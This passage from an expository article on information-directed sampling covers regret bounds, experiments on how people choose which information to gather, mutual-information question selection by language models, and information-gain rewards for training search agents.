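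With a suitable β, the regret over T rounds satisfies, for every possible target at once,

regret ≤ 2√(Γ × T × information needed for the target) + 2 × T × shortfall

where Γ bounds the information ratio and the shortfall is a root mean square. Suppose there are a million equally promising drug combinations described by ten features, so that Γ = 5. Identifying the best takes 13.8 nats. A target that takes 3 nats might fall short by 0.05.

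| Patients | Limit when aiming for the best | Limit when aiming for the easier target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 1,662 | 1,775 |

With more patients, finding the exact best action becomes worth the extra trials. The guarantee covers both targets, so nobody has to choose between them in advance.

In Arumugam and Van Roy's simulations, some values of β led the agent to the best option sooner than Thompson sampling, because the easier target was still the best option. They averaged only ten runs per setting. Their paper *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* combines learned targets with the information ratio. With 50 options, the combination did slightly better than ordinary information-directed sampling when payoffs were successes or failures, but no better when they were normally distributed.

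If the options form a continuum, such as every possible dose, the entropy of the best one can be infinite, and the original bound then sets no limit. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) proves bounds that cover this case.

### Objections and replies

**Computing the information is slow.** In the first simulation, each decision took 0.011 seconds with information-directed sampling and 0.000025 with Thompson sampling. With 70 options, the times were 0.19 and 0.000028 seconds. The variance version was no faster there, but for normally distributed payoffs it has a simple formula and took 0.003 seconds with ten options. The bounds of K/2 and d/2 also hold for the variance version.

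Another reply is to estimate regret and MI from random samples and account for the error. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) does this for problems where the agent knows which variables influence which, so that patients on one treatment also provide evidence about other treatments. Its regret bound includes a term for the sampling error and reduces to the usual bound when the estimates are exact.

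**The rule looks only one step ahead.** Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, measured how far this leaves it from optimal in problems small enough to solve exactly. The rule is optimal when every option is equally informative, but too cautious when one option, like the old drug, has a known payoff.

Suppose the clinic gives each patient 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Hirling and colleagues adapt the ratio to this setting by adding a small multiple of the current entropy to the MI. The clinic then stops trying the new drug as soon as its failures outnumber its cures by one, while the best plan waits until the difference is two. Without the square, the clinic stops when the best plan does. Hirling and colleagues found that this version usually did better, though it explores too much in some problems where both options are uncertain.

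**The guarantee depends on the prior.** The limit of 15 lost cures is an average over the clinic's prior. If the new drug really is better, which had a prior probability of 0.2, the limit guarantees only that the clinic loses no more than 15 / 0.2 = 75 cures on average. If the prior probability had been 0.001, the same calculation would give a limit of 1,900, which is more than the 250 cures a clinic would lose by never trying the better drug.

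Many statisticians want a guarantee that holds whichever state is true. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) replaces the posterior with an "optimistic posterior", which gives extra weight to states in which high payoffs are possible, and *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) extends the approach to problems where only a few features matter. Russo and Van Roy also found some evidence for the original rule by simulating 10,000 rounds with three options whose success rates were fixed at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The regret seemed to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is the slowest rate possible in the long run, but they left the proof open.

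### Learning from human choices

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between its answers. Each choice takes people time, so it matters which answers they compare.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that existing optimistic methods can collect comparisons that fail to reduce the important uncertainty, so the methods' regret can grow linearly with time over exponentially long periods. Li and Yan instead direct comparisons at the reward differences that matter most for improving the model's behaviour.

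*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) adds a mutual information term to the expected reward and, like Arumugam and Van Roy, simplifies what the agent has to learn. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). With fewer than 20,000 human choices, its method matched a standard method trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Information-directed exploration was one of three changes behind the gain, along with a network that models uncertainty about the reward and a small positive adjustment to each training signal. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving came from the information term.

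## Do people and machines that choose by information gain decide well?

Information-directed sampling needs a probability for every option and every possible result. People rarely have these probabilities, and those a language model produces can be inconsistent. Psychologists have therefore set up situations in which the query with the highest MI is not the one that leads to the best decision, and observed which one people choose. Computer scientists have run similar comparisons on programs that ask questions or search for documents.

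### Guessing a species from one feature

Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, asked students to tell apart two species of simulated plankton, a and b. Species a made up 70% of the specimens. Each specimen had two features with two forms each, such as a yellow or black eye, which gave only probabilistic clues to its species. Participants first classified specimens with both features visible, and a smiling or frowning face showed whether they were right. They continued until nearly all their guesses were the best available, which took the typical participant about 700 to 1,100 specimens, depending on the condition. On each of 101 further trials, both features started hidden and participants could uncover only one before guessing.

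Nelson and colleagues used a computer search to find probabilities for which two scores disagreed as much as possible about the better feature. One condition looked like this:

| | Share of species a with the feature | Share of species b with the feature | MI in bits | Rise in the chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature F | 0% | 24% | 0.135 | 0.072 |
| Feature G | 57% | 0% | 0.280 | 0 |

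Feature G resembles test C. If it is present, the specimen certainly belongs to species a, which was already the best guess. If it is absent, the probability of species a falls to 0.501, so a is still the best guess. Feature F gives half as many bits, but its presence corrects a guess that would have been wrong. The last column shows the VoI when a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

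Of the 113 people who mastered the learning task, 28 or 29 took part in each of four conditions. In this condition, 82% of participants uncovered F most of the time, and the median participant did so on 97% of the trials. The share was also 82% in a second condition with a similar conflict. Another condition put MI in conflict with the total distance that the belief moves, a measure that fails Order-invariance. F had the higher MI and also improved the guess more, and 27 of 28 participants preferred F.

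A follow-up tested whether people prefer the feature with higher MI when two features improve their guesses equally. Both features raised the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.75, but one had an MI of 0.311 bits and the other 0.189. Only 12 of 22 participants preferred the one with higher MI. In these tasks, people seem to have valued information only for improving their next guess.

The result depends on how people learn the probabilities. Nelson and colleagues also gave the same figures as percentages, in a story about aliens, and asked which feature would help most. Only 27% preferred F in the condition in the table, so most people picked the feature that could never change their guess. Participants who did both tasks showed no detectable consistency between them. A doctor who reads a test's sensitivity and specificity off a page is in the same position as the people who saw percentages.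 Nelson and colleagues also cite a 1988 experiment on medical diagnosis by Baron, Beattie and Hershey, whose participants valued tests that could change their beliefs but not improve their diagnosis.

### When the two correct answers pay differently

In the plankton task every correct guess was worth the same. Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, kept the plankton but paid real money, and in some conditions they paid more for recognising one species, x, than the other, y. They searched by computer for two environments in which one feature, A, was better for accuracy and the other, R, was better for earnings under unequal pay. The value of each feature, in cents per trial, and its MI follow from the published probabilities:

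| Environment | Pay for a correct x or y | VoI of A | VoI of R | MI of A | MI of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2 or €2 | 15.7 | 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.113 |
| 1 | €2 or €1 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 0.050 | 0.113 |
| 2 | €2 or €2 | 36.3 | 0.3 | 0.316 | 0.224 |
| 2 | €2 or €0.20 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.316 | 0.224 |

Since MI ignores the pay, it picks the same feature in both rows of an environment and is wrong in one of them.

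In Meder and Nelson's first experiment, 80 of 91 volunteers mastered the classification with smiling and frowning faces as feedback. They then heard what correct answers would earn and chose one feature to uncover on each of ten trials. In the second experiment, participants received points in the unequal ratio as feedback during learning and had to maximise them, even if that meant naming the less likely species. Only 43 of 80 people managed this within two hours, and one who did not said, "It feels weird to be wrong".

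| Feedback while learning | Pay while searching | People who mostly uncovered A |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Equal | 27 of 39 |
| Right or wrong | Unequal | 28 of 38 |
| Unequal points | Equal | 2 of 23 |
| Unequal points | Unequal | 0 of 20 |

The pay on offer during the search had almost no effect on which feature people uncovered. They chose the one that would have served them best under the feedback they had learned with. In the third row, this cost them about 15 cents per trial in environment 1 and 36 cents in environment 2, without improving their accuracy.

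MI does not explain the pattern. In environment 1 under unequal pay, R had more bits and more value, yet 14 of the 20 people who had learned from right-or-wrong feedback preferred A. Meder and Nelson suggest that people build something like a decision tree while they learn, with the most useful feature at the root, and keep using it when the stakes change. Correcting this habit would require a hard calculation. Participants have learned how likely species x is for each *pair* of features, so for each form of each feature they would have to average over the other, hidden feature before weighing the pay.

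In a third experiment, the people from the second were told the same probabilities and pay in words and numbers, and were offered a €5 bonus for ranking the features correctly. They showed no reliable preference, and the unequal pay did not make them favour R more.

### People who can keep asking

Participants in the plankton studies had to decide after seeing one feature. In *Does the utility of information influence sampling behavior?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2012), players could keep gathering information before deciding. Each game hid a letter shape on a grid, and the player knew it was one of two, for example L or D. Players uncovered as many squares as they wanted, losing one point for each. They then painted the squares that seemed to belong to the shape, losing two points per mistake.

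Markant and Gureckis scored every available square by its MI with the hidden arrangement and by its expected savings, which is the expected fall in painting penalties minus the point charged for looking. The two scores differ because hypotheses differ in size. Suppose the hidden shape is one of three rectangles. Ruling out any one of them has the same MI, but ruling out the largest leaves four squares in doubt and ruling out the smallest leaves eight.

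Sixteen students played 30 games each. Their choices fell among the five best squares by MI on about 57% of trials, and among the five best by expected savings on 35%. A model based on MI fitted the choices of all 16 better than one based on savings. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with nested rectangles, could not have shown this difference because the two scores ranked the squares almost identically.

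This result doesn't necessarily contradict what Nelson and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. A player who can uncover more squares has a reason to value an observation that only narrows the possibilities, just as a doctor who can repeat test C does. Expected savings counts only what a square would save if the player had to paint immediately afterwards. Markant and Gureckis acknowledge that both their models consider only one step ahead. Their savings score also assumes that players paint at random in proportion to their beliefs, when always choosing the likelier colour would lose fewer points. The experiment therefore shows that MI describes people's choices better than a short-sighted approximation of VoI does, but not that the players chose worse than a planner who cared only about points.

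The players stopped at the best moment in 50% of games, too early in 46% and too late in 4%. *Costly information sampling* (2019) reports the opposite error in a task where people could buy information before pointing at a target. They adjusted correctly when the costs changed, but nearly all of them bought more than was optimal.

People may not be computing MI. In the letter game the hidden arrangement fixes the content of every square, so the entropy of a square's result equals its MI, and a player who looks where the outcome is hardest to predict behaves like one who maximises MI. The two strategies lead to different choices when some queries are less reliable than others. The toss of a coin one believes to be fair has a very uncertain outcome but gives little information about whether the coin is biased. Markant and Gureckis report in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative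 during self-directed learning* that people choose queries by how uncertain the outcome is, which makes their search less efficient when some queries are unreliable. A doctor who followed this rule would choose a coin toss, whose outcome has an entropy of 1 bit, over test A, whose result has an entropy of 0.925 bits.

### Estimating mutual information from a language model's guesses

A program that picks questions for a language model has to avoid the same trap. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built one for games such as Twenty Questions, in which a player has to identify an unknown thing with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Nobody gives the program a list of candidates or their probabilities, so it has to get both from the language model. Each turn goes as follows:

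1. Ask the model for a varied batch of candidates that fit the answers so far.
2. Check each candidate against every earlier answer, again by asking the model. Discard the ones that do not fit and treat the rest as equally likely.
3. Ask the model for several possible questions.
4. For each question and each candidate, read off the model's probability that the answer would be "yes".
5. Estimate each question's MI from these probabilities, ask the best question and record the answer.

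Because MI is symmetric, the estimate in step 5 equals the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy once the candidate is known. Suppose four candidates are left: a shark, a frog, a cow and an eagle. For "Does it live in water?" the model might give "yes" probabilities of 0.98, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.02. Their average is 0.405, which gives an entropy of 0.974 bits. The entropies for the individual animals average 0.349 bits, mostly because of the frog, so the MI is 0.625 bits. For "Is it beautiful?" the model might give 0.5 for all four animals. The answer then has an entropy of 1 bit whether or not the animal is known, so the MI is zero.

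Choudhury and colleagues tested the program on six language models from 2024, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things to identify. A second copy of the same model was given the target and answered the questions. They also tested plain prompting and several rival methods, some of which differ from the program in a single component. The figures below are averages over the 18 combinations of model and category.

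| How the program picks the next question | Right answer at the end |
|---|---|
| The model asks whatever it likes | 30% |
| The model reasons in writing, then asks | 40% |
| The model sees the same candidates and questions and picks the one it judges most informative | 39% |
| The question that splits the candidates most evenly | 55% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 58% |
| Highest MI | 71% |

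MI beat every rival in all 18 combinations, though success rates varied considerably. With GPT-4o, the success rate for animals rose from 45% under plain prompting to 93% with MI. With Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the success rate for miscellaneous things rose from 10% to 26%.

The 13-point gap between the last two rows comes from choosing by the entropy of the answer, the habit that Markant and Gureckis found in people. Using MI instead takes no extra computation here, because both of its terms come from the same probabilities. In a test with film recommendations, the program asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions and then suggested ten films. Choosing the questions by MI led to better-rated suggestions than plain prompting did, while using the entropy of the answer alone gave no improvement.

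The gain from MI persisted when a different language model gave the answers. This matters in practice because real people will not answer the way the questioner's own model expects. But all the answers in these tests came from language models.

### Beliefs that do not fit together

A Bayesian agent gets the same MI between the candidate and the answer whichever way it calculates it. A language model's replies don't come from a single joint distribution. You can ask the model for a candidate and then for that candidate's answer, or for an answer and then for a candidate that fits it. Choudhury and colleagues point out that these two procedures generally imply different joint probabilities.

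They ran the whole program with the calculation reversed, measuring the uncertainty about the candidate after each imagined answer, and the average success rate fell from 71% to 42%. They recommend measuring uncertainty about whichever is simpler, the candidate or the answer. A language model can give a usable probability for "yes" or "no", but its probabilities over everything a person might be thinking of poorly reflect the information it has learned.

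Removing step 2 caused an even larger drop. Even with the earlier answers in view, a language model can still propose candidates that those answers rule out, and it tends to settle too early on a few candidates. Both problems got worse as the game went on. When the program estimated MI from these raw beliefs, it succeeded in only 27% of games, and in 11 of the 18 combinations it did worse than a model that simply chose its own questions.

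Choudhury and colleagues' repair is crude because it weights every candidate that survives filtering equally, however plausible it is, so the estimated MI may be fairly inaccurate. This seems not to matter much for choosing a question, since a question that divides a varied list of consistent candidates and has a clear answer for each will usually be good.

Twenty Questions doesn't test whether MI picks the right questions when stakes differ, because every target is worth the same, every question uses one turn and the number of questions is fixed in advance. Stakes do differ for an assistant that books travel. Suppose it doesn't know whether a customer wants a window or an aisle seat, or which of two dates the customer means, and each possibility is equally likely. Either question would give one bit of information. If the wrong seat costs the customer €4 and the wrong date €300, asking about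 the seat is worth €2 and asking about the date €150. If an interruption costs the customer the equivalent of €3, the assistant should ask only about the date.

*InfoPO*, a training method for assistants that receive incomplete requests, goes part of the way towards this. It rewards a question by how much the user's reply changes what the assistant does next, so a question earns little if the reply is surprising but doesn't change the plan. However, changes of the same size can differ in value. A positive result on test A switches the doctor from not treating to treating with both the original treatment and the harsher one, which has a threshold of 0.5. The switch is worth 27.9 with the original treatment and 2.9 with the harsher one.

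### Paying a search agent for each piece of evidence

*InfoPO* is one of several training methods that use information as a reward. Most of them train search agents, language models that query a search engine several times before they answer. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so an agent that searched four times gets no indication of which search helped. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang et al., 2026) adds a reward for each turn, equal to the rise in the model's probability of the correct answer. This reward can be computed only in training, when the correct answer is known.

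Some successors use the rise in the logarithm of the probability:

reward for turn t = log2 [ P(answer given question and evidence 1 to t) / P(answer given question and evidence 1 to t - 1) ]

This is the PMI between the correct answer and the new evidence, given the question and the earlier evidence. Adding up the turns, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

total reward = log2 [ P(answer given question and all evidence) / P(answer given question) ]

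This is the PMI between the answer and everything the agent found. Suppose an agent has to find the birthplace of a film's director and reads three documents.

| | Probability of the correct answer | Rise in probability | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 0.04 | | |
| After document 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2 |
| After document 2, about a namesake | 0.08 | -0.08 | -1 |
| After document 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 3 |
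| Total | | 0.60 | 4 |

Plain rises in probability add up in the same way, but they divide the credit among documents differently. A document that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gets 3.3 bits and a plain rise of 0.009, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 gets 0.85 bits and a plain rise of 0.4. The plain rise corresponds to a payoff that is not strictly proper, but that matters less here than it did for the doctor's report, because the agent is choosing searches rather than a probability to announce.

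Because the sum telescopes, an agent cannot earn more by finding the same fact twice or by spreading it over several turns. But the split between turns can be unfair. If document 1 only names the director, and the model knows nothing about that person, the probability of the right birthplace may not change. The turn that finds document 3 then gets the whole reward, although the agent would not have known what to search for without document 1. The same happened with the encrypted laboratory report and its key.

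The total also includes no penalty for searching, so if the probabilities are accurate, an agent rewarded this way has no more reason to stop than a doctor who orders tests by MI alone.

*TIPS* addresses the related worry that the added reward might change which behaviour is best. It uses potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that planners build from Φ. Here Φ depends on the likelihood of the correct answer under a separate teacher model. As in planning, the bonus is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if the last step subtracts the final Φ. On seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with *TIPS* gave 11.8% more answers that were exactly right than one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

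### Do these rewards produce better searchers?

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026), which uses the log form, reports the clearest gain in a single experiment. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. The F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.252.

| Reward | F1 after 50 training steps | F1 after 200 steps |
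|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.430 | 0 |
| Final answer and PMI per turn | 0.429 | 0.518 |

The two runs were level after 50 steps, but then the one without rewards for single turns collapsed. Both used GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences in their rewards. Dou's groups contained two attempts each. An attempt with a formatting error scored -2, and as these errors spread, more and more pairs had two attempts with the same score, which gave the method nothing to learn from. By step 150, every output broke the format. In the other run, the rewards for single turns kept the scores in a pair different.

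Dou describes the solution as injecting variance, with information gain as one way to do it. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving some reward on each turn than for using PMI as that reward. The reward may have tracked something useful, since successful searches collected an average of 4.06 nats and unsuccessful ones 2.10. But the share of answers that matched exactly peaked at 0.242 after 100 steps and fell to 0.150 by step 200, while F1 kept rising.

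Single turns in Dou's data earned anywhere from -17 to +29 nats. A gain of 29 nats multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about four trillion. Such large gains are possible because PMI favours rare events, and a long, specific answer starts with a minute probability. To keep these values from outweighing the F1 reward, Dou normalised the two kinds of reward separately, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. This has two drawbacks that Dou does not discuss: the normalised rewards no longer telescope, and a turn that helped less than the average earns a negative reward.

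Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, ran a controlled comparison that the field had lacked. They trained four methods with the same code on the same 9,000 questions and tested them on five sets of questions. The four included IGPO and a method that rewarded only the final answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the five sets, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses.

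| Model and format for calling the search tool | Final answer only | IGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, its native format | 49.5 (1.7) | 49.1 (3.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its native format | 45.2 (2.1) | 33.8 (2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B, simple tags | 42.4 (2.1) | 42.9 (1.9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple tags | 39.6 (2.1) | 38.1 (2.0) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple tags | 45.5 (2.0) | 29.7 (1.0) |

Rewarding only the final answer worked best of the four methods in three of the five settings, and IGPO was best in none. By contrast, Wang et al. found that IGPO consistently beat strong baselines.

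The worst result was on the base model, which had no training in following instructions. Zhao and colleagues infer that such a model makes poor use of the documents it is given, so the change in its probability of the correct answer is mostly noise. Choudhury and colleagues had the same problem with raw beliefs in another setting. In both cases, the formula for the information is right but the probabilities put into it are wrong.

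Zhao and colleagues also compared how the agents searched on 2,000 further questions, using the strongest model. IGPO averaged 3 searches per question, against 2 for the agent rewarded only for its final answer. About 40% of the documents returned by each IGPO search had already appeared in earlier turns, compared with 4% for the other agent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this repetition to failed attempts, where the reward for the answer is near zero and the information rewards dominate the update. An untrained model continuing from the same histories repeated 36%, so much of the repetition probably came from continuing to search after the useful documents had run out. IGPO got the most answers right on these questions, 66.1% against 64.0%. Whether two extra points justify 50% more searches depends on the cost of a search, which neither the reward nor the test included.

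Flaws in the training data had a larger effect than the choice of reward. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard Wikipedia collection lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points. When they trained only on questions answerable from the original collection, IGPO scored highest of the four methods, at 47.9%, compared with 46.1% for rewarding only the final answer.

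Another weakness of rewards based on PMI is that they are small when the model that judges the evidence already knows the answer. The agent trained on final answers got 1,697 of those 3,321 questions with missing documents right at least once, presumably from memory. If the judge already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, no set of documents can earn more than about 0.15 bits, however well the agent searched. The reward therefore depends on which model is the judge. IGPO and *A²TGPO* (2026) use the probabilities of the model in training, which change as it learns, and *A²TGPO* adjusts them for answer length. Dou uses a frozen copy of the starting model so that the same evidence earns the same reward throughout training.

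Other recent methods give the information signal a smaller role. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards the agent only for the final answer and for notes that contain the correct answer, and uses information gain to adjust how strongly the agent learns from each search step. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the gain during training to choose which partly finished searches to extend into several versions, so that computation goes to the promising ones. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) uses the signal in distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher.
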